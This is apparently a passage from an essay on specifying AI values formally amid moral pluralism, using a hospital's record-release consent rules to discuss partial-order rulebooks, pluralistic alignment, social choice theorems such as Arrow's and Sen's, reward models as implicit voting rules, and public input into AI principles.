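### The argument from incommensurability

A *utility function* assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. It therefore ranks every pair of outcomes, either placing one above the other or treating them as equal. In Isaiah Berlin's value pluralism, as Spizzirri presents it, basic values such as liberty, equality, mercy and loyalty have no common measure, and some conflicts between them have no correct resolution. If that is right, no such ranking exists, and no utility function can represent human values completely.

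A utility function can represent two outcomes as neither better nor worse than each other only by giving them the same number, which doesn't work for some conflicts between values. Suppose a patient wants to share her record with a specialist and her family objects. In outcome A, the hospital respects her decision and the family falls out. In outcome B, the hospital overrides her and the family stays united. Suppose neither is better. If A and B had the same number, any slight improvement to A, such as five minutes less paperwork, would make it better than B. But five minutes of paperwork hardly settles a conflict between a patient's autonomy and her family's unity, so A and B can't have had the same number. Philosophers call this a *small-improvement argument*.

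One reply is that a correct ranking exists and people merely don't know it. The small-improvement argument doesn't refute this, because someone who is unsure which of two outcomes is better would remain unsure after a tiny improvement to one of them. Another reply is that people make such choices all the time, which reveals how they rank the options. But a choice only shows which option someone took, and the same person might have taken the other without making a mistake.

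Even if Berlin is right, the argument only rules out specifications that need a complete ranking. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of harm needs one because it gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. The hospital's consent rule can work without one, since it only separates permitted traces from forbidden ones and doesn't imply that any two permitted traces are equally good.

Much alignment research relies on utility functions. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited four influential papers on training AI with human feedback. They worked through these in order of citation count, kept 94 that dealt with value alignment, and had two people annotate each one.

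| Finding | Share of the 94 papers |
|---|---|
| Neither defines nor describes "values" | 79% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% |
| Uses utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly | 87% |
| Doesn't say which group's values the AI should follow | 91% |

The choice of starting papers probably raised some of these figures. All four papers concern training on human feedback, and Smart and colleagues note that this method inherently involves maximising utility. The sample also ends in 2024 and offers little evidence about formal verification.

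The annotators also agreed less often than the paper's text suggests. The text gives an average agreement of around 85 percent, but the 15 figures in the paper's table average about 70 percent. Agreement was 84 percent on whether a paper uses utility maximisation and only 54 percent on whether it assumes a single basic value or several. The study is therefore better evidence that researchers use utility functions than that they reject value pluralism.

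### How a rulebook ranks outcomes

A specification can rank some outcomes and leave others unranked. Mathematicians call such a ranking a *partial order*. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes such a method, used for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy.

Each *rule* in their system is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates some requirement, with 0 for full compliance. A *rulebook* is a finite set of rules with a ranking of their importance, which may be incomplete. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a more important rule that x violates less than y does.

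Suppose an obstacle appears in front of a car that is going too fast to stop.

| Action | Collision rule | Lane-marking rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the lane | 1 | 0 |
| Cross the double line | 0 | 1 |

The collision rule is more important than the lane-marking rule. Crossing the line violates the lane-marking rule more than staying does, but it violates the collision rule less, so crossing is at least as good as staying. Staying is not at least as good as crossing, because it violates the collision rule more and no rule is more important than that one. The car should therefore cross the line. If nobody had ranked the two rules, neither action would be at least as good as the other, and the rulebook would leave the two actions unranked.

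An incomplete ranking can still rule out many options. In another example, a car that must get past a stationary vehicle has four possible paths.

| Path | Blocked | Leaves the lane | Passes too close | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Longer than a |
| c | No | Yes | No | Longer than b |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Avoiding a blocked path is the most important rule, and keeping the path short is the least important. The rules about lanes and clearance lie in between, and neither ranks above the other. Path a is worse than all the others, and d is worse than c because it is longer and otherwise the same. The rulebook does not rank b against c. A region where clearance matters more can add that priority, which makes c the best path, and a region where lanes matter more can add the opposite priority, which makes b the best. Neither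 addition can make a or d the best path.

Censi and colleagues prove in general that every strict preference survives when someone ranks two previously unranked rules, merges equally important rules using positive weights, or adds a new rule at the bottom. They therefore suggest a shared rulebook that each country extends with its own rules, such as which side of the road to drive on. But a new rule anywhere above the bottom can overturn existing preferences. A community that regards family consent as fundamental would want it near the top, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

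The partial order suits the Moral Machine data quite well. A shared rulebook could include the preferences for saving more lives and for saving the young without ranking them, and leave open whether to save the child or the two pensioners.

Ranking a system's rules can look like a technical task but sometimes involves a moral choice. In one experiment, nuTonomy's engineers gave a test car's planning software simulated input in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres away, one in each lane. At 9.5 metres per second and with limited braking, the car needed 12.9 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the software planned to swerve and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path allowed more braking. When collisions that would be the car's fault counted more, it planned to stay in its lane and hit the vehicle there at a higher speed. People can reasonably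 disagree about whether avoiding blame should matter more than reducing the impact, but the rulebook at least makes the choice visible.

Rulebooks also solve a problem in Drechsler and Plump's demonstration program, which couldn't distinguish between sending a surgeon one record and sending the whole ward's records. A rule measures the degree of violation, so it can count the unnecessary records.

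At the time, nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that about 200 rules would cover all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including the rule against scaring farm animals. These are the company's own figures, and the paper's examples are simplified.

### One rule with local settings

The hospital may not need a ranking if it can give one formula different settings. Let K be the set of people who have to consent to a release:

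**G( release → for every person i in K: (¬withdrawnᵢ S consentᵢ) )**

K contains only the patient if she decides alone, and also includes, for example, her brother if her family decides with her. The formula applies the old consent rule to each person in K, and a verifier can check the agent for every possible K at once. Someone also has to ensure that K is never empty, because a condition on "every person in K" is automatically true when K has no members, and the agent could then release anything.

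Rules can also contain explicit exceptions. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe a language for rules of the form "when something happens, then respond, unless". Lawyers, ethicists, users and others agree on the rules, and software then searches them for conflicts. Here are two of the rules for a robot that assists people at home:

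- When the smoke alarm goes off, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When the user is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the user doesn't assent. In that case, don't call for four minutes.

Suppose the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. One rule requires a call by the third minute and the other forbids any call before the fourth. The software finds this conflict before anybody uses the robot. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which works because the robot always has two minutes to call after the smoke alarm goes off.

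Their software also reports that the rule about falls is too restrictive for the robot's purpose. One danger is that an unconscious user can't assent, so the rule forbids the robot to call for help for four minutes unless its software treats silence as assent. The formal check can show that two rules conflict, but people have to decide how the robot should respect a refusal without abandoning someone who can't speak.

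Exceptions to exceptions need careful formalisation. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives the example of a healthcare robot that opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, but opens them even then if the user is highly distressed. Earlier formalisations treated "unless" as "or", which leads to logical inconsistencies when a rule has several exceptions. A cultural exception, such as one about who may see a patient undressed, would have the same problem.

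### The cost of satisfying everyone

The hospital could also keep several specifications and allow only the actions that all of them permit. This avoids ranking the communities' values, but it may leave the agent with few actions it can take.

Suppose each of ten communities forbids 10 percent of the possible actions. If they all forbid the same actions, 90 percent of actions are acceptable to all ten. If each community's prohibitions are independent of the others', the share is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If no two communities forbid the same action, the prohibitions cover every possible action and the share is zero.

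| Each community forbids | Same prohibitions | Independent prohibitions | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 0% |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 50% |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 90% |

The method therefore has few drawbacks if the prohibitions are narrow or coincide. Some evidence suggests that the most important ones might coincide. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* notes that participants' strongest preferences in the Moral Machine experiment held across cultural groups. However, they were choosing between two bad outcomes, and preferring one doesn't mean they would forbid the other in general.

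The percentages count all actions equally. If the forbidden 10 percent include sending a record to an emergency surgeon, the harm is much greater than the table shows. The method can also fail completely if communities require actions as well as forbid them. If one community requires the hospital to tell a patient's family about a serious diagnosis and another forbids it, no action satisfies both rules, and staying silent violates the first.

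With local settings, the hospital only has to apply each community's rule to that community's patients. 90 percent of the actions remain available for each patient, however little the prohibitions overlap. But this works only if each action concerns a single patient. A genetic test result, for example, also reveals something about the patient's brother, who may belong to a different community.

The hospital could assign each specification a probability instead of requiring agreement. If it thought there was a 70 percent chance that a patient wanted to decide alone, it could calculate the chance that a release would be unacceptable to her. This is useful if the hospital doesn't know what the patient wants. But if it knows that she and her brother disagree, the probabilities would only set how much weight each person's wishes get.

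### Choosing between unranked options

Spizzirri accepts that a formal object can represent several values without a common scale, but argues that this only postpones the problem, because the system eventually has to choose one action. It can then apply a hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily or ask a person, and he thinks asking about every decision would take too much human work.

NuTonomy's practice supports him to some extent. According to Censi and colleagues, developers resolve the remaining ambiguities "until a total order is obtained" before a car drives. The planner therefore uses a rulebook that ranks every rule, even if the version people discuss leaves some unranked.

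Whether this matters depends on why two options are unranked. Censi and colleagues value incomplete rankings because such rankings leave details nobody cares about to the implementation. In Berlin's view, values are unranked even though people care about them deeply. A partial order represents both situations the same way. The hospital could therefore label the conflicts that matter and let the agent choose freely only in the others.

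For the labelled conflicts, the agent has three options. It can abstain, ask somebody or follow a local rule.

Abstaining isn't neutral. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) point out in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* that any way of handling a situation leads to some outcome, and they treat always waiting for a human as a decision like any other. If an agent withholds a record whenever a patient and her family disagree about releasing it, whoever opposes the release always gets their way.

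The workload from asking staff depends on how often conflicts arise. If the agent handles 3,000 requests a month and 2 percent involve a labelled conflict, staff have to answer 60 questions, which seems manageable. At 40 percent, they would have to answer 1,200. The hospital could ask each patient once, on admission, whether her family should take part in such decisions. This would settle most cases in advance, but it assumes that the patient has the authority to choose who decides. A community that leaves such matters to the family might object to the question.

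Following a local rule produces a definite answer without ranking the communities against each other. However, a written instruction may not be enough to make an AI model follow that rule. Libert and colleagues gave nine leading models three dilemmas, including whether to stop a chemical leak without the required permission, and reworded each one without changing any morally relevant fact. At the same level of severity, the rewording changed how often a model took the action by up to 99 percentage points, and no model behaved coherently across all three dilemmas. A gate that reads K from the patient's file would apply the same rule regardless of the request's wording.

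Spizzirri is therefore right that no formalism eliminates hard choices. But a specification can define which options are unacceptable, which conflicts a person must resolve, and which local rule applies. This is not a complete account of human values, but it may be enough for many safety requirements.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Researchers who want AI models to serve people with different values often use a classification from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. It distinguishes three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

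| Kind | Definition | Possible formal specification for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| **Overton** | The model gives all reasonable answers to a question | Every reply about sharing records mentions each option on an approved list |
| **Steerable** | Given a value, culture or perspective, the model's response faithfully reflects it | Every release has the consent of everyone in the patient's K |
| **Distributional** | The model is as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is | The agent applies the patient-only rule in 70 percent of cases if 70 percent of patients favour it |

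Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. A formula can require the agent to mention every option on a list, but somebody has to write the list, and software has to recognise each option however the agent words it. Overton pluralism also fits advice better than action, because the agent can explain to a patient that some families decide together and others don't, but it can't both release a record and withhold it.

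Distributional pluralism is harder to express because it concerns how often a system gives each answer. If a population is divided 70 to 30, either answer on a given occasion is consistent with that split, so no formula about a single trace of one case can capture it. A specification in Dalrymple and colleagues' sense can, because it applies to the agent's whole policy and can refer to probabilities. For example, it could require the probability of applying the patient-only rule to be between 0.68 and 0.72.

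But the hospital shouldn't want an agent that picks a rule at random in proportion to how many patients favour it. Suppose 70 percent of patients want to decide alone and 30 percent want their family to take part. The agent would choose wrongly for 42 percent of patients on average (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), while always using the majority's rule would be wrong for 30 percent. Sorensen and colleagues say that randomness is undesirable where a system's behaviour needs tight control. They see distributional pluralism as useful mainly for modelling a population's views, for instance when testing a survey.

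Steerable pluralism is the best match for a formal safety specification, because a setting such as K can determine which rule applies. For open-ended conversation, checking whether a response "faithfully reflects" a perspective would need a learned predicate or human judges. Even correct answers don't always show that a model has adopted the intended perspective. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares how models make decisions for different organisations. In one domain, it found similar accuracy among models whose decision processes matched the organisation's policy to very different degrees. The consent gate avoids this problem because it only has to block releases that violate the rule, whatever the model's reasons for requesting them.

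Sorensen and colleagues also warn that broad categories can stereotype the people they are meant to represent. If the hospital inferred K from a patient's surname or language, it would give some families a say that the patient never wanted. The formula works just as well with a setting for each patient, so the hospital doesn't have to assume that everyone in a community agrees.

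## Who decides which specification applies

Suppose the hospital's patients know what they want and experts have turned each view into an exact formula. The hospital has one agent, which can follow only one formula when it handles a record, so somebody still has to choose which formula that is.

### A vote that goes round in a circle

The hospital is considering three rules for releasing records:

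- **I**: the individual patient has to consent.
- **F**: the family decides.
- **C**: the clinician decides.

Its patients fall into three groups of equal size.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | F | C |
| 2 | F | C | I |
| 3 | C | I | F |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer I to F, groups 1 and 2 prefer F to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to I. Each rule loses to another by two groups to one, even though each group's own ranking is consistent. This is called a *Condorcet cycle* in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions.

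The hospital could hold two votes, in which the winner of the first faces the remaining rule. The order then determines the result:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| F against C | F | F against I | I |
| C against I | C | C against F | F |
| I against F | I | I against C | C |

Whoever sets the agenda can pick the rule, even if everyone votes honestly. Giving two points for a first choice and one for a second doesn't settle the choice either, because all three rules get the same score.

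The hospital could also draw lots. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the *maximal lottery*, a random choice that no other option or mix of options beats by majority on average. In this case it gives each rule a one-in-three chance. That treats the groups equally, but whichever rule comes up, two thirds of the patients would have preferred one particular alternative.

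### What Arrow's theorem excludes

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this isn't just a problem with majority voting. If there are at least two voters and three options, no method of combining their rankings meets all of these conditions:

1. It works for any rankings the voters submit.
2. It produces a complete ranking without cycles.
3. If everybody ranks one option above another, so does the result.
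4. The order of two options in the result depends only on how voters rank those two.
5. No single voter always gets their way.

Majority voting violates the second condition, as the cycle shows. Letting the medical director decide violates the fifth.

Scoring by points violates the fourth condition. Suppose three members of a hospital committee prefer I to F and two prefer F to I. Someone then proposes F′, the family rule with a longer form to fill in, and all five members rank it just below F. The totals are now 7 points for F, 6 for I and 2 for F′, so the family rule wins even though no member has changed their ranking of I and F.

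With luck, the hospital may also not need the first condition. Majority voting would not produce a cycle if all patients placed the rules on a line from patient control to clinician control, with family control in the middle, and liked a rule less the further it was from their favourite. Group 3 doesn't fit this pattern because it ranks the middle rule last.

Arrow's theorem shows that no voting rule can meet all five of its conditions at once. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) infers from this that no unique voting rule for training AI systems on human feedback can treat everyone who gives feedback equally. That inference is too strong, because majority voting and points-based voting both treat all voters equally.

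The theorem also assumes that voters submit only rankings. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) mentions a proposal to use approval voting for the highest-level decisions in AI design. In approval voting, each person says yes or no to every option, which suits a safety specification because it has to separate the acceptable from the unacceptable. If group 1 can accept both I and F, and the other groups accept only their favourites, F wins with the approval of two groups. But F still isn't adequate for group 3, which has to live under it despite finding it unacceptable.

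### Rights against unanimity

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* treats a theorem by Amartya Sen as more serious. Sen proved that no method can always follow unanimous preferences and also give each of at least two people the final say over some personal matter.

Suppose a research database accepts one record per family. Ana dislikes the database and would prefer that her family send nothing, but she would rather send her own record than have her careless brother Ben send his. Ben would most like Ana to send hers, but he would rather send his own than have the family send nothing.

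- Ana has the final say on her record, so sending nothing beats sending Ana's.
- Ben has the final say on his, so sending Ben's beats sending nothing.
- Both prefer sending Ana's record to sending Ben's.

These three judgments form a cycle. The hospital's consent rule breaks the cycle by leaving out the last one. Ana refuses and Ben agrees, so the database gets Ben's record, although both siblings would have preferred it to get Ana's. That seems a tolerable consequence of letting people control their own records.

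Libert and colleagues keep a weaker version of unanimity, under which a system should choose one option over another if every stakeholder prefers it and every relevant authority permits it. Ana has authority over her own record and hasn't permitted its release, so the condition doesn't apply and no cycle arises. In a 2026 manuscript, *Unified AI alignment is impossible*, two of them and other co-authors argue that one system can't be fairly aligned with several stakeholders. They regard this weaker version as the part of preference aggregation that survives. The weaker version would stop an agent from doing something that everybody opposes, but it can't settle the choice between I, F and C.

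### When principles conflict rather than people

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sets Arrow's theorem aside because some of its constraints may not apply to AI, such as the assumption that nobody can compare how strongly different people feel. He is more worried about theorems in population ethics, which would cause trouble even for a single decision-maker. One of them works roughly like this:

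1. Start with a population of very happy people. Make them slightly happier and add many people whose lives are barely worth living. This doesn't seem to make the world worse.
2. Now make everyone equally well off, at a level slightly above that of the newcomers. This seems at least as good, because it removes the inequality.
3. The result is a huge population of people whose lives are barely worth living. By these steps it is at least as good as the original population, which most people would deny.

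Most AI systems don't decide who will exist, but Eckersley points out that a system that allocates doctors' time has to trade off length of life, quality of life and fertility. He argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about lives shouldn't have an objective that ranks every outcome, and should treat some comparisons as uncertain.

He also proves that one uncertain comparison isn't enough to break a cycle. Suppose the hospital accepts the majority's verdicts that I is better than F and F is better than C, and leaves only the comparison between C and I open. The first two verdicts imply that I is better than C, so that comparison isn't open. At least two of the three comparisons have to be open. The hospital could keep just one verdict, but the votes give it no reason to choose one over the others.

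### The vote hidden in training

Developers who train a model on human feedback also combine people's preferences. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. Halpern and colleagues explain that with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, the reward model ranks answers exactly as a points system would. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that AI alignment already uses a voting rule, often unintentionally.

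The model therefore has the same problem as F′. AI systems generate many near-copies of the same answer, and the number of copies can change which answer training favours. One remedy is to give less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone then has to define when two answers are close.

Real reward models are more restricted, because they have to score answers that nobody has compared. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies models that add up an answer's features with fixed weights. It proves that the standard training method can produce a model that scores answer B above answer A even if everyone prefers A. The same weights have to fit all the comparisons, and the best overall fit may get a unanimous one wrong.

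However, Ge and colleagues also designed a method that always respects unanimity and follows the majority whenever the majority's preferences form a ranking that the model can represent.

Later work is mixed. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) proves that a large class of training methods can fail the majority condition even with idealised data. The algorithm in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) violates both conditions less often than the standard linear model and can handle data with cycles. All of these results concern particular methods, so they don't show that combining preferences is hopeless, but they are a reason to choose the voting rule deliberately. A hospital that votes openly on I, F and C at least has to make that choice.

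### A shared minimum of prohibitions

The hospital may not need to choose between whole sets of values if it can find prohibitions that everybody accepts. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes basing these prohibitions on *negative rights*, which protect people from interference. A right not to be killed is negative, whereas a right to education is positive because somebody has to provide the education. The paper proposes starting with rights that already have wide support, such as the right to life and the protection of property.

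Bajgar and Horenovsky propose listing these rights in a convention rather than defining them in a formula. A system of adjudication, similar to courts, would decide disputed cases. An AI system would learn to predict these decisions and reject any plan that would probably violate a right. In a formal specification, "violates a right" would be a learned predicate, with the adjudicators' rulings as the correct labels. As with other learned predicates, the system may find plans that its predictor wrongly accepts. Bajgar and Horenovsky describe the proposal as a partial contribution that lacks a concrete technical solution.

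A review of 84 published lists of AI principles provides some evidence of agreement, as 60 of them included avoiding harm and 47 included privacy. But people who endorse the same word can disagree about how it applies to particular cases. All three groups of patients could sign a declaration in favour of privacy and then interpret privacy differently, as I, F or C.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that the overlap between people's preferences shrinks rapidly as the group grows, so humanity as a whole shares no detailed preferences. This is a stronger objection to a shared list of goals than to a short list of prohibitions, since people who want very different things may still all want not to be killed. But such a list of prohibitions would probably forbid the hospital from selling records to strangers and not specify who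 must consent to an ordinary release.

A minimum of negative rights can also leave out requirements that matter for safety. If the agent withholds an unconscious patient's record from the surgeon, it hasn't interfered with her in the usual sense, but she may die. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader complaint that a system can avoid every listed harm without benefiting anyone much. That matters less here, because a safety specification doesn't have to make a system beneficial. Bajgar and Horenovsky also say their constraints may need to be combined with positive goals.

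### A fair process instead of agreed values

Gabriel and Keeling (2025) accept that people have different values and propose aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but objects that it "moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process".

The objection has some force. Suppose the hospital asks the three groups whether to choose a rule by points, by lottery or by a committee of clinicians. Each group could work out which procedure favours its own rule, and their rankings of the procedures could form another cycle. A vote on how to choose among the procedures could also produce a cycle.

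But disputes about procedure can be easier to settle. Under a lottery, no group knows in advance which rule will win, so none can support the lottery just because it expects to get its way. People can also agree that some procedures are unfair without agreeing on which is best. For example, hardly anyone would defend letting an administrator set the order of the votes in secret.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses a demanding version of fairness, in which principles must be justified to each stakeholder on grounds that none can reasonably reject. It acknowledges that people may not reach such an agreement. Patients who think families should decide and patients who see this as a betrayal may both be reasonable, and the hospital still needs a rule while they disagree.

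Formal methods can help check the process itself. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) suggests testing AI systems under collective control against conditions from social choice theory. One such condition, *participation*, is that nobody should get a worse outcome because they stated their preferences. Checking this requires comparing what the system does with and without a person's input, which makes participation a hyperproperty, like the rule that an insurer's letters must not reveal a diagnosis.

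But such conditions are much weaker than fairness. Another of them, *Pareto efficiency*, forbids choosing an outcome if another is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. *AI of the People* points out that an outcome can pass this test even if it is ideal for one person and terrible for everyone else.

### Different rules in different places

The three groups could also stop looking for a common rule and, if each has its own hospital, use separate specifications. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) observes that two nations or companies that can't agree on a policy for a shared AI system may prefer separate ones. Laukkonen and colleagues want communities to be able to customise AI systems, with many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one.

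The division can go down to individual users. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes systems that take weights as input, so each user can adjust the balance between goals such as helpfulness and safety. This works when a patient wants blunter advice about her own diet, but not when a laboratory wants its DNA synthesiser to refuse fewer orders, because a pathogen could infect people who had no say in the setting.

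Cross-border effects cause the same problem for countries. Suppose 20 countries write their own rules for DNA synthesisers, and each has a 95 percent chance of writing rules that keep dangerous sequences out. If these chances are independent, the probability that all 20 succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. A disease that spreads from one country can reach the other 19, however good their rules are. Bajgar and Horenovsky think binding international regulation is probably necessary for harms of this kind.

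Medical records cross borders too. A woman from a region with rule I may fall ill in a region with rule C, while her family lives in a region with rule F. The regions could agree that a patient's home rule always applies. That agreement is itself a shared specification, but a much smaller one, and people can support it without agreeing about who should consent. Separate rules are therefore a reasonable answer to the dispute between the three groups, but a poor one for systems whose failures spread.

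### What happened when companies asked the public

In 2023, Anthropic took part in the Collective Constitutional AI project. About 1,000 Americans suggested principles for an AI system and voted on them, and researchers trained a model on the result. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers the governance of AI alignment, this model showed less social bias than one trained on standard principles. This suggests that public input needn't make a model worse, but a measure of bias doesn't show whether the participants would have approved of the model's behaviour. OpenAI funded similar experiments through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme.

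In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to compare possible answers to contested questions, then checked their judgments against its Model Spec. It reported that people mostly agreed with the document, and it made some changes where they didn't. Participants could influence the text, but OpenAI organised the survey and decided which changes to make.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) tested a method that generates candidate constitutions from people's reasons and values. Participants preferred these constitutions to those from a rival method when they compared whole documents, but had little preference when they compared individual principles. The method has no procedure for ratifying a constitution, so *Beyond Preferences* recommends that developers check with the people concerned before using one.

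The difference between judging a whole text and judging its parts matters for anyone who wants to put principles to a vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that combining judgments about principles raises the question of whether the result is consistent. Suppose three members of the hospital committee vote on these statements:

| Statement | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
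| Nobody may see a conscious patient's record without consent | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same rules apply to conscious and unconscious patients | Yes | No | Yes |
| A surgeon may see an unconscious patient's record without consent | No | Yes | Yes |

Each member's answers are consistent, and each statement passes by two votes to one. But the first two statements together imply that the surgeon needs consent, which contradicts the third. If the hospital put all three into a natural-language specification, the contradiction could go unnoticed until a surgeon asked for a record. Software could find it before the agent went into use if somebody translated the statements into formulas.

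These exercises produced or revised prose, so they are evidence that members of the public can contribute to a natural-language specification, but not that they can contribute to a formal one. *Crypto x AI* concludes that companies have explored democratic methods but don't seem to have adopted them meaningfully.

### Can people scrutinise a text they can't read?

A formal text helps public debate because it commits its writers to a definite answer. Halpern and colleagues make this case for social choice theory, which they say makes the value judgments in a voting procedure more transparent. If the hospital publishes its formula, anyone who finds a trace that it wrongly permits can prove that the formula permits it. The hospital can't reply that it meant something else, as it could if its rule only required "appropriate" consent.

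But most patients can't read temporal logic. They would have to rely on an English explanation, which may not match the formula, as with the database rule whose comment described a different requirement. Halpern and colleagues also write that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at expressing it formally.

Few people read statutes either, and the public relies on lawyers, journalists and campaigners to read them. This could work for formal specifications if enough independent people learned to read them. Publishing the formula won't achieve much if the only people who can read it work for the hospital or the company that sold it the agent.

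Patients can also judge cases instead of formulas. Suppose the only relevant facts are whether the patient, the family and the clinician each agree to a release, which gives eight possible cases. The three rules give the same result when everyone agrees and when nobody does, but they differ in the other six cases. A patient can look at those six and say which releases she would accept.

This gets harder with realistic rules, because 20 yes-or-no facts produce more than a million combinations. People can only look at a sample, and whoever picks the sample can influence the result. A hospital that wanted rule F could show mostly cases in which a caring family prevents a mistake. Patients' representatives should therefore be able to add their own cases.

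An open vote and a readable rule can still fail to address what people object to. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to a set of AI safety research priorities that followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They warn against "pluralism washing", pointing out that technical methods for accommodating different values don't solve deeper problems of bias and power, and can distract from them. The hospital could let every patient choose between I, F and C, publish all three formulas and count the votes honestly. That wouldn't help a patient who doesn't want an AI agent to handle her records at all, unless the hospital also let her refuse.
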